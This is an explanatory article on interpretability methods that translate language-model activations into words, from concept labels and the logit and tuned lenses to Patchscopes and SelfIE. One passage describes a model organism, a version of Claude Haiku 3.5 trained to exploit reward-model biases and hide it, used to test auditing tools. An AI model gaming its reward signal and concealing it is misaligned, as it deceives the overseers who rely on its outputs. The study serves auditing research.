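# Translating a Neural Network's Internal Activations into Natural Language

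## What it means to translate an activation into words

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate vectors, long lists of numbers called activations. Whatever the network works out before it writes, such as which rhyme will end a line of verse, exists only in these lists, and much of it never appears in the output. A person can't read this information just by looking at the numbers.

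Methods for turning activations into words date from about 2017. The early ones returned ranked lists of single concepts or tokens. By 2026, the most elaborate used a second language model to write several paragraphs about one activation vector. People who audit AI models want such translations because a model's written output can leave out what caused it. Judging a translation is harder than producing one and requires some knowledge of where the activation's numbers come from.

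### One sentence on its way through a transformer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude continues with "8". The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can give the number of legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

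Claude is a transformer, as nearly all current language models are. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. From then on it keeps one running vector at every token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that interpretability researchers still work with. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in, so that the vector after any layer is a plain sum:

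h = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "is" can include information from "legs" and "webs". The second part, the MLP block, works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product gives a score for each token, and here "8" scores highest.

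Elhage and colleagues also work through a transformer with no layers. Its starting vector goes straight to the unembedding matrix, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". With the spider prompt, it would have to predict from "is" alone. In a model with layers, information about the spider and its leg count must therefore enter the stream between the starting vector and the unembedding matrix, and most translation methods read activations from these middle layers.

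An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry has a fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix connected to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in those entries. So if the residual stream carries meaning, it does so in directions.

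### Concepts as directions

The idea that networks store concepts as directions goes back to word vectors. Researchers found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general version, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Each concept has its own direction v, the concept vector, and an activation is a weighted sum of the concepts present:

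h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

The weight x gives the strength of each concept. At the end of the spider prompt, we might expect the activation to contain a lot of "spider", some "counting", and a direction for "a number comes next". Representing concepts as directions suits the network because a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a direction in a single step.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use these extra directions to store more than n concepts, which they call superposition. This causes interference, in which an active concept makes its neighbours appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts. Their smallest experiment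 gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features can still grow exponentially with n even if later layers must be able to read each one linearly.

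It is less clear how well real models fit this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some concepts are. The strong version is false on current evidence. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such claims are meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

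Superposition was also the leading explanation for why some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but that explanation is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. In reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. This dispute is about neurons, and the residual stream has no comparable preferred axes, so anyone reading the stream still has to find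 the directions some other way.

Researchers have two standard ways of finding these directions. One is a **linear probe**, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels, which learns one direction for one concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The activations encoded the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", which the researchers had not tried first.

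A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone must then work out what each direction stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. One direction found in Claude 3 Sonnet stood for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Once researchers have found a direction v, they can also use it to change the model's activations. **Steering** replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the model then continues its computation from the changed activation. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge entry pushed Claude's output towards the bridge. A negative α suppresses a concept.

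### The task, and two limits on the words

Translating an activation means taking it as input and returning words. The words may come from a lens, which is a fixed map from the activation to a ranked list of tokens. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation as though it came from the last layer. The words may also come from a verbalizer, a language model that receives the activation in place of an ordinary token and writes text about it. Natural language autoencoders, for example, train a verbalizer together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the text.

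Either way, the result depends on which concepts the target model represents and which words the lens or verbalizer can use, and the concepts and words do not have to match.

A model can represent a concept without having a word for it. Claude can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a lens applied during this task showed essentially no number tokens. When the prompt instead asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and Claude answered "46". The model had the count in both cases, but during ordinary writing the count was not in a form that the lens could translate into words. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name. Some concepts may not yet have a name in any language.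 Elhage and colleagues (2022) give the example of a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a protein-folding network, might discover before chemists do.

The opposite mismatch is a word with no corresponding concept in the activation. Because a verbalizer generates fluent text and draws on broad general knowledge, it can add plausible details. Given an activation that encodes spiders and legs, it might add that the passage comes from a children's quiz book, which would be only a reasonable guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say their most serious worry about verbalizers in principle is that they could draw inferences beyond the activation and describe structure that is not there. A lens cannot add details in this way, but it always ranks tokens, so some token comes top even when the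 activation holds nothing the vocabulary can express.

### Four questions to ask of a description

Suppose a tool returns "spider" for the activation at "is". One can ask:

1. Is the description true of the input text?
2. Is the information present in the activation?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Could a reader have got it from the text alone?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The activation at the prompt's opening word, "The", cannot contain anything about webs, because attention copies information only from earlier words to later ones. A description of that activation that mentions webs would be true of the sentence but unfaithful to the activation. If a model represents its input incorrectly, a faithful description of the activation would be false of the text.

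An activation can also contain a representation that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. In another experiment from the Claude study, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the concept vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" at similar rates in all of these cases. So "the model represents the passage as Spanish" was correct throughout, but it would have been wrong as an explanation of why the continuation was in Spanish, or at least would have pointed to the wrong representation.

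The comparison with the text alone is the easiest to forget. Any adult who reads the prompt can infer "spider" without examining the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all the tests they use to track their verbalizer's accuracy. A description can be true, and the information in it can be present in the activation and used by the model, without adding anything to what a reader could learn from the prompt. The goal is to find privileged information, meaning facts about the model's internals that its input does not reveal.

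### Substitutes for the right answer

Another French speaker can check a translation from French, but no one can read an activation directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that researchers generally lack ground truth for what an activation encodes and cannot observe a model's beliefs directly. Plausibility is poor evidence that a translation is correct. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite a growing body of work in which standard tools, including probes and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a dead salmon scanned in 2009, in whose brain the usual statistics of the time found activity related to human emotions. To check translations, researchers therefore set up situations in which they know at least part of the answer.

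The easiest way to check a verbalizer is against **facts known from the input**. In one dataset that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The verbalizer gets activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer comes from the user's instruction. A correct answer from the verbalizer may be a good guess, and a wrong one is hard to interpret because the information may be missing from that particular activation, or present but hard to put into words.

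Researchers can test a description against the activation more directly with **planted concepts**. They add a concept vector to the stream and check whether the description mentions the concept. In the Claude study, the model acted as its own describer. Researchers planted "lightning" while it read a prompt that mentioned a possible implanted thought, and it named lightning when asked. This worked in a majority of trials across many concepts. The prompt did not mention lightning, so the model could not have got the answer from the text. It is still unclear whether an added vector resembles the way the same concept arises naturally.

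A **model organism** is a model that developers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fabricated academic paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so if Haiku adds chocolate to an omelette, an auditor can check a proposed explanation against the known cause. But developers implant these behaviours through narrow training, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) caution in *Would this change your answer?* that results vary with how the model was trained and may not carry over to behaviour that arises without such training.

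**Interventions** help test whether the model uses a representation. If Claude gets to "8" legs through the intermediate step "spider", replacing the "spider" vector with the one for "ant" should change the answer to "6", and it does. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top prediction 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model represented "spider" before "8", and that the swaps didn't work merely because the "spider" vector had some "8" mixed into it.

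**Predictions of behaviour** can test an explanation without access to the true cause. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30, which suggests that the original names had misled the model. A good explanation of the model's activations should let someone predict that drop before running the test. A perceptive reader might also predict it from the code and the wrong answer alone, so Karvonen and colleagues compare each tool with a forecaster who sees only the transcript.

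## Naming activations from fixed lists of concepts and tokens, 2017 to 2023

Before language models could describe activations, researchers matched them to names from a predefined list. They started with image classifiers, where anyone can judge whether a name fits by looking at the images.

### Names for parts of image models

The usual image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of values showing how strongly it responds to each part of the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave these units names. They assembled images in which people had already marked the scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they kept only the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent, and compared those regions with the marked areas for each concept:

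overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

The unit was named after the concept with the largest overlap, if that overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it did not affect how the networks ranked.

Bau and colleagues then asked people whether the names fitted. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the names in the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, but only 37 percent in the first. They accepted 91 percent of the labels written by other people in the last layer and 82 percent in the first, so people could describe what the first-layer units responded to. The list had too few colours and textures to describe these units.

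They also tested whether single units were the right thing to name. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the layer matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. In this network, at least, the original units matched nameable concepts much better than random directions did.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions instead of units and let the user supply the concept. Suppose the concept is "striped". The user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear probe to tell their activations apart at one layer. The vector at right angles to the probe's boundary is the **concept activation vector** v. Kim and colleagues then measured how much the network's "zebra" score rises when the activation moves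 slightly towards "striped":

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · v

Their summary number is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this sensitivity is positive.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained each vector, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discarded concepts whose scores didn't differ reliably from 0.5. A vector that passes this test may still not represent quite what its name suggests. When they used a vector trained on pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The vector reflected whatever distinguished the CEO pictures from random ones, which probably included suits.

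Both methods need someone to think of the concept first. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a caption for each unit instead. Its training data came from people who looked at the image regions that most activated a unit and described what the regions had in common. They covered about 20,000 units from seven vision models, with three descriptions each. To caption a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, E, and searches for the description d with the highest value of

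log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe these regions with d. The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people use for almost any unit, and λ, set to 0.2, controls the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, vague captions have an advantage.

MILAN could produce captions such as "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent on the earlier lists. On four held-out networks, its captions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. It also mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes gave generic captions such as "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such captions, notes that MILAN depends on a specially collected set of human descriptions, which limits its use on other tasks.

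### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human describers with GPT-4. They labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which for each neuron goes roughly as follows:

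1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a separate GPT-4 simulator the explanation and some text, without the real activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

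More than 1,000 neurons got an explanation scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. They were much higher for directions that OpenAI's researchers had adjusted to be easier to explain, which averaged 0.718 in one layer, compared with 0.147 for single neurons.

Even a high score leaves a lot open, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed with a small calculation. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. But the score comes from ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, and the error shows up only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the chance of that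 is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is one in a thousand, the wrong explanation goes undetected about 99.5 percent of the time, so the score can't reliably distinguish an exact label from one that is too broad.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues wrote test sentences for 300 of the neurons that had scored 0.8 or more. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that fitted their explanation, and only 50 percent of the words they fired on fitted it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among these neurons, the original scores had almost no correlation with performance on the new test (−0.1).

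The score also doesn't measure what effect the neuron has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or could be keeping count of sentences. In either case it would get the label "full stops" and the same score. Huang and colleagues tested for effects by swapping activations between prompts. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", swapping in its activation for a different year should change the answer. They found little or no effect of this kind.

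It's unclear how much this second result counts against the labels, because if the network spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may do nothing even when its label is accurate. Huang and colleagues suspect that single neurons are the wrong level to study. Still, the evidence falls well short of showing that a neuron labeled "represents years" produces the model's answers about years. Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which measured how GPT-2's output changed when simulated activations replaced the real ones, but it took too much compute to run on every neuron.

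### Word vectors as a dictionary

All of these methods first find a unit or direction and then look for its name. Another approach starts with vectors that already have names. CLIP makes this possible because it has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to map a picture and its caption to nearby vectors in the same space. Passing the word "coffee" through the text encoder gives a vector for coffee without any labelled photographs.

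Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used such vectors as a dictionary. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. SpLiCE then writes the vector z of an image as a sum of a few dictionary vectors, by finding the weights w that minimise

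‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at least 0

C is the matrix with one column per dictionary entry, so Cw is the weighted sum of word vectors. The first term measures how far this sum is from the image's vector. The second is the total of the weights, and raising λ increases the penalty on that total, so most weights end up at exactly zero. In practice, 5 to 20 words remain. Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. They also had to subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, because the two kinds of vector lie in separate regions even though CLIP is trained to place matching images and text close together.

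The results can reveal features of the data as well as the model. "Swimwear" came up often for the "woman" class of a standard image dataset, and a manual check found that at least 70 of the class's 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. The words also correspond to information that a classifier can use. Setting the weight of glasses-related words to zero in pictures of faces cut accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 percent, but cut accuracy at classifying gender only from 97 to 96 percent.

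But the sum often reconstructs the image's vector no better than a dictionary of random vectors does. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic detail, since the sum still classifies images well. Some of it is clearly semantic, though, because many ImageNet classes are species that no dictionary entry names, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names improved accuracy significantly. Sometimes a combination of entries can describe a class that has no entry of its own. The curly-coated retriever, a black dog with a poodle-like coat, came out as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

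This line of work is still active. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with learned ones, such as those of sparse autoencoders. A learned dictionary can fit the activations better, but its entries have no names. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues extend CLIP's word vectors to other image classifiers by learning a linear map between CLIP's space and the classifier's. They then erase combinations of concepts to find the smallest sets whose removal changes the classifier's answer. This at least addresses whether the classifier depends on the named concepts.

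Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every image and tries to rebuild image vectors exactly out of word vectors, which is impossible because the two kinds of vector lie in separate regions. Their method, GRACE, trains one network to choose the weights for all images. Training requires only that each rebuilt vector be closer to its own original than to the vectors of other images, and that pairs of images stay about as similar as they were. On a test of video similarity, GRACE's weights had an average correlation of 0.56 with human judgements, against 0.51 for SpLiCE's. Using reconstructed vectors still lowers accuracy considerably, from 62 percent of ImageNet pictures classified correctly with CLIP's original vectors to 48 percent with GRACE's reconstructions and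 43 percent with SpLiCE's.

Another option is to build the dictionary into a language model from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B with a concept layer between the transformer and the output. They extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to annotate more than a trillion tokens of text. The layer is additive, so the score of each output token splits exactly into contributions from the labeled concepts and an unlabeled remainder. The layer takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters, and the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. The model certainly uses its concept vectors, because it computes its output from them, but whether each vector represents the concept it is labeled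 with must be tested empirically.

### The logit lens

An ordinary language model already contains a dictionary of named vectors, the rows of its unembedding matrix. In 2020, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this matrix on the middle layers of GPT-2, and called the result the **logit lens** in the post *interpreting GPT*. ("Logits" are the token scores.)

The residual stream is a running sum, so for an activation h at some middle layer,

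final scores = W (h + everything the later layers add)

where W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero:

lens scores = W h

Real models also normalise the vector before multiplying, which we can ignore here. Take a model with two-dimensional activations, a vocabulary of three tokens, and an activation h = (0.2, 0.9). Each token's score is the product of its row with h:

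| Token | Row of W | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.2 |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| hole | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 |

The lens returns "coffee, hole, black". "Hole" ranks a close second even though the activation points almost straight at "coffee", because the rows for "hole" and "coffee" overlap. So a high rank does not by itself show that the model has represented that token's meaning.

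In GPT-2, the lists often made sense well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the start of "autoregressive", the guess was first "oreceptor" and then "oregressive". Guesses typically progressed from nonsense, to words of the right general kind, to good guesses, although some tokens skipped a stage. In a sentence that repeated the word "plasma", the correct token reached the top only in the last few layers, so the model must have stored it until then in a form that the lens ranked low.

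The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. If a network rotated its activations at every layer, it could make the same predictions while the lens returned gibberish. nostalgebraist explains the lens's success by noting that each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and that the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both would tend to keep the layers in similar coordinates. nostalgebraist also warns that activations probably contain other information that token scores can't show.

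### The tuned lens

The logit lens failed to extract plausible predictions from several other models, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network.

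Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so that leaving it out gives the unembedding matrix an unfamiliar kind of vector. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. Their **tuned lens** corrects both, with a learned vector b for the average addition and a learned matrix A for the drift:

tuned lens scores = W (A h + b)

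Each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues trained them on ordinary text, with the model frozen, to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models they tried, with much less bias towards particular tokens. They also found that the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

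A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, whether or not the model has computed it by that layer, so the prediction may not show what the activation contains there. Suppose the later layers of the toy model usually add (0.8, −0.3). The activation (0.2, 0.9) then becomes (1.0, 0.6), with scores of 1.0 for "black", 0.6 for "coffee" and 1.16 for "hole". A tuned lens can learn b = (0.8, −0.3) and output "hole" at the middle layer. This correctly predicts the model's output, but the activation at the middle layer still scores highest for "coffee".

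Similarly, if activations containing "spider" often lead to "8", a tuned lens could learn to output "8" for the spider prompt at a layer where the model has only computed "spider". This would hide the intermediate step. It won't happen everywhere, because a single linear map can learn only shortcuts that hold across many texts. The tuned lens is good for finding when the final prediction becomes available, but riskier to use for finding what the model computes on the way. The Jacobian lens of 2026 also corrects for changing coordinates, but it uses an activation's average effect on present and later outputs instead of training on the final answer.

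### From activations to weights

The unembedding matrix can also translate a model's weights. Belrose and colleagues credit this use to 2022 work by Geva and colleagues, Dar and colleagues, and others. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector u to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying u by W shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers, without running the model on any text. In the toy vocabulary, a neuron with u = (−0.3, 0.6) gives −0.3 for "black", 0.6 for "coffee" and 0.12 for "hole", so it mainly raises the score of "coffee" and lowers that of "black".

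This calculation complements the GPT-4 labels, which describe the text that activates a neuron but not the neuron's effects. If the neuron that fires on full stops turned out to promote capitalised words, that would support the capital-letter explanation over the sentence-counting one. But the calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it may produce a list of unrelated tokens for a neuron that mainly passes information to later layers.

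### Only what is on the list

Network Dissection drew names from a list of 1,197 concepts, SpLiCE from 15,000 words and phrases, and the logit lens on GPT-2 from 50,257 tokens. MILAN and GPT-4 wrote free text, but only to label units in advance, so describing a new activation with those labels still means picking from the ones already written. If the right name isn't on the list, a reader may not be able to tell. The toy vocabulary contains "black" and "hole" but has no entry for a black hole. At best, a lens would rank both words near the top, but it might do the same for a hole painted black.

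## Asking a model to describe its own activations, 2024 and 2025

A language model can write "black hole" because it writes one token after another. A lens doesn't generate text this way, since it only scores every token once. In early 2024, two research groups used this ability to describe activations. They took an activation from one run of a model, put it in place of a word in a second prompt, and let the model continue writing. This produces free text about a single activation, without training or a fixed list to choose from.

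### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general procedure. Suppose a sentence mentions the United States, and we want to know what the model's activation at "States" contains.

1. Run the model on the sentence, which is the source prompt, and save the activation h at one position ("States") and one layer.
2. If necessary, apply a mapping f to h. In most of the experiments f leaves h unchanged.
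3. Start a second run on a target prompt, such as "The largest city in x", and compute up to a chosen target layer.
4. At that layer, replace the activation at "x" with f(h). Then compute the remaining layers and let the model write.

The second run has no access to the source sentence, so anything in the output specific to that sentence must have come through h. It can also use a different model, with f translating h into that model's coordinates.

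The logit lens is the special case in which the target layer is the last layer and h is left unchanged. No layers remain after the replacement, so the model only multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, which gives W h, and the target prompt has no effect. The tuned lens is the same, except that f(h) = A h + b. With an earlier target layer, the remaining layers process h together with the words of the target prompt, and the model can go on to write "black" and then "hole".

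Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested a Patchscope on the lenses' own task, predicting the model's next token from a middle layer. Their target prompt repeated a few random tokens, in the pattern "cat → cat; blue → blue; x", to encourage the model to name whatever was at "x". In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the Patchscope matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or a version of the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens. The comparison is a little uneven because the Patchscope runs the remaining layers, which the lenses skip.

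The next test asked for facts. For 12 kinds of fact, they took the activation of a subject such as "States" from GPT-J, put it into a prompt such as "The largest city in x", and checked whether the right answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. They compared this with linear probes trained for each kind of fact. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 and significantly less accurate on one. Some of the results, as percentages averaged over source layers:

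| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The scoring favored the Patchscope, which was counted as correct if any target layer produced the answer, while the probe made only one prediction. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little data for training a probe.

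More importantly, a correct answer doesn't mean that the activation contained the fact. The activation at "States" may have encoded only "United States", and the layers after the patch may then have recalled New York City, as they would for ordinary text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Asking for a general description avoids some of this problem. The target prompt listed three names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended in "x". When the activation at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" replaced the one at "x", the model Vicuna-13B wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" for layers 1 and 2. For layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and for layer 6 it described Diana herself. So the activation at the last word seems to incorporate information from the earlier words over several layers, in which a lens is of little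 help.

In the same experiment, the descriptions for "Paris Hilton" went from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to Paris Hilton by layer 6, but from layer 7 onwards the model instead described "x" as a placeholder for a variable. Each activation went into the same layer it came from, so an activation from layer 7 replaced "x" only from layer 7 upwards, and the words that followed could still copy information about the letter "x" from the layers below. Over 400 well-known and obscure names, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's for about five layers and then slowly less similar. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the copied information may have caused this decline.

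Patching also corrected some reasoning errors. On 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, Vicuna-13B could answer each step separately but got only 20 percent of the full questions right. Moving the activation from the end of the company's description to the end of "The current CEO of" raised this to 50 percent, counting a question as solved if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36 percent. At least in the questions that patching solved, the activation must have identified the company well enough for the model to use it.

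### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method at about the same time, using the chat model Llama-2-70B-Chat. Its target prompt is a short conversation in which the user's message is five placeholder tokens and the assistant's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method replaces all five placeholders with the same activation, and the model completes the summary. In Patchscopes terms, the target layer is always 3 and there is no mapping.

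Once the model has written a few words, the rest may simply follow from those words. If a description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might have contained only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each token of the description a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(token | prompt, text so far, h) − P(token | prompt, text so far)

The second probability comes from a run with the placeholder left in. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.05 without it, its relevancy is 0.85. After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.78 without it. Its relevancy would be only 0.02, so a reader should give it little weight. A high score means that the activation affected the word, but the word may still be an incorrect reading of the activation.

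To check correctness, they used text-based games in which an object's state follows from a series of events. They took the activation at the last mention of the object and asked the model to choose between the true state and a false one. Over 3,400 examples, it chose correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the layer. This was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples, a good result for a method with no training. But accuracy at the weaker layers was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

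Some errors had little to do with the activation. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose neither option in 27 percent of its replies, compared with 4 percent for the 70-billion version. When they did choose, the two models were about equally accurate.

SelfIE's open-ended descriptions are more interesting but harder to check. For a physics question about syrup, they mentioned "glittery" in early layers, then thickness, then viscosity. A person could guess these sensible steps from the question.

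### Why this works without training, and why it often doesn't

It is surprising that the method works, because the model learned to process words at the bottom of the network and here it receives a vector from much further up. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layers share a representation because each one adds to the same residual stream. nostalgebraist gave much the same reason for the success of the logit lens. The logit lens moves an activation up to the last layer, while SelfIE moves it down to layer 3, where the model can treat it like any other word that the prompt asks about.

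The match is far from perfect, though. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that activations taken from late layers gave fewer correct facts, probably because these layers are already preparing the next token. In SelfIE, accuracy was generally higher when activations were inserted below layer 20, perhaps because later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the position where the model writes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an untrained copy of the target model as a verbalizer, it wrote nonsense, which they attribute to the fact that it had never received an activation from that layer in place of a word.

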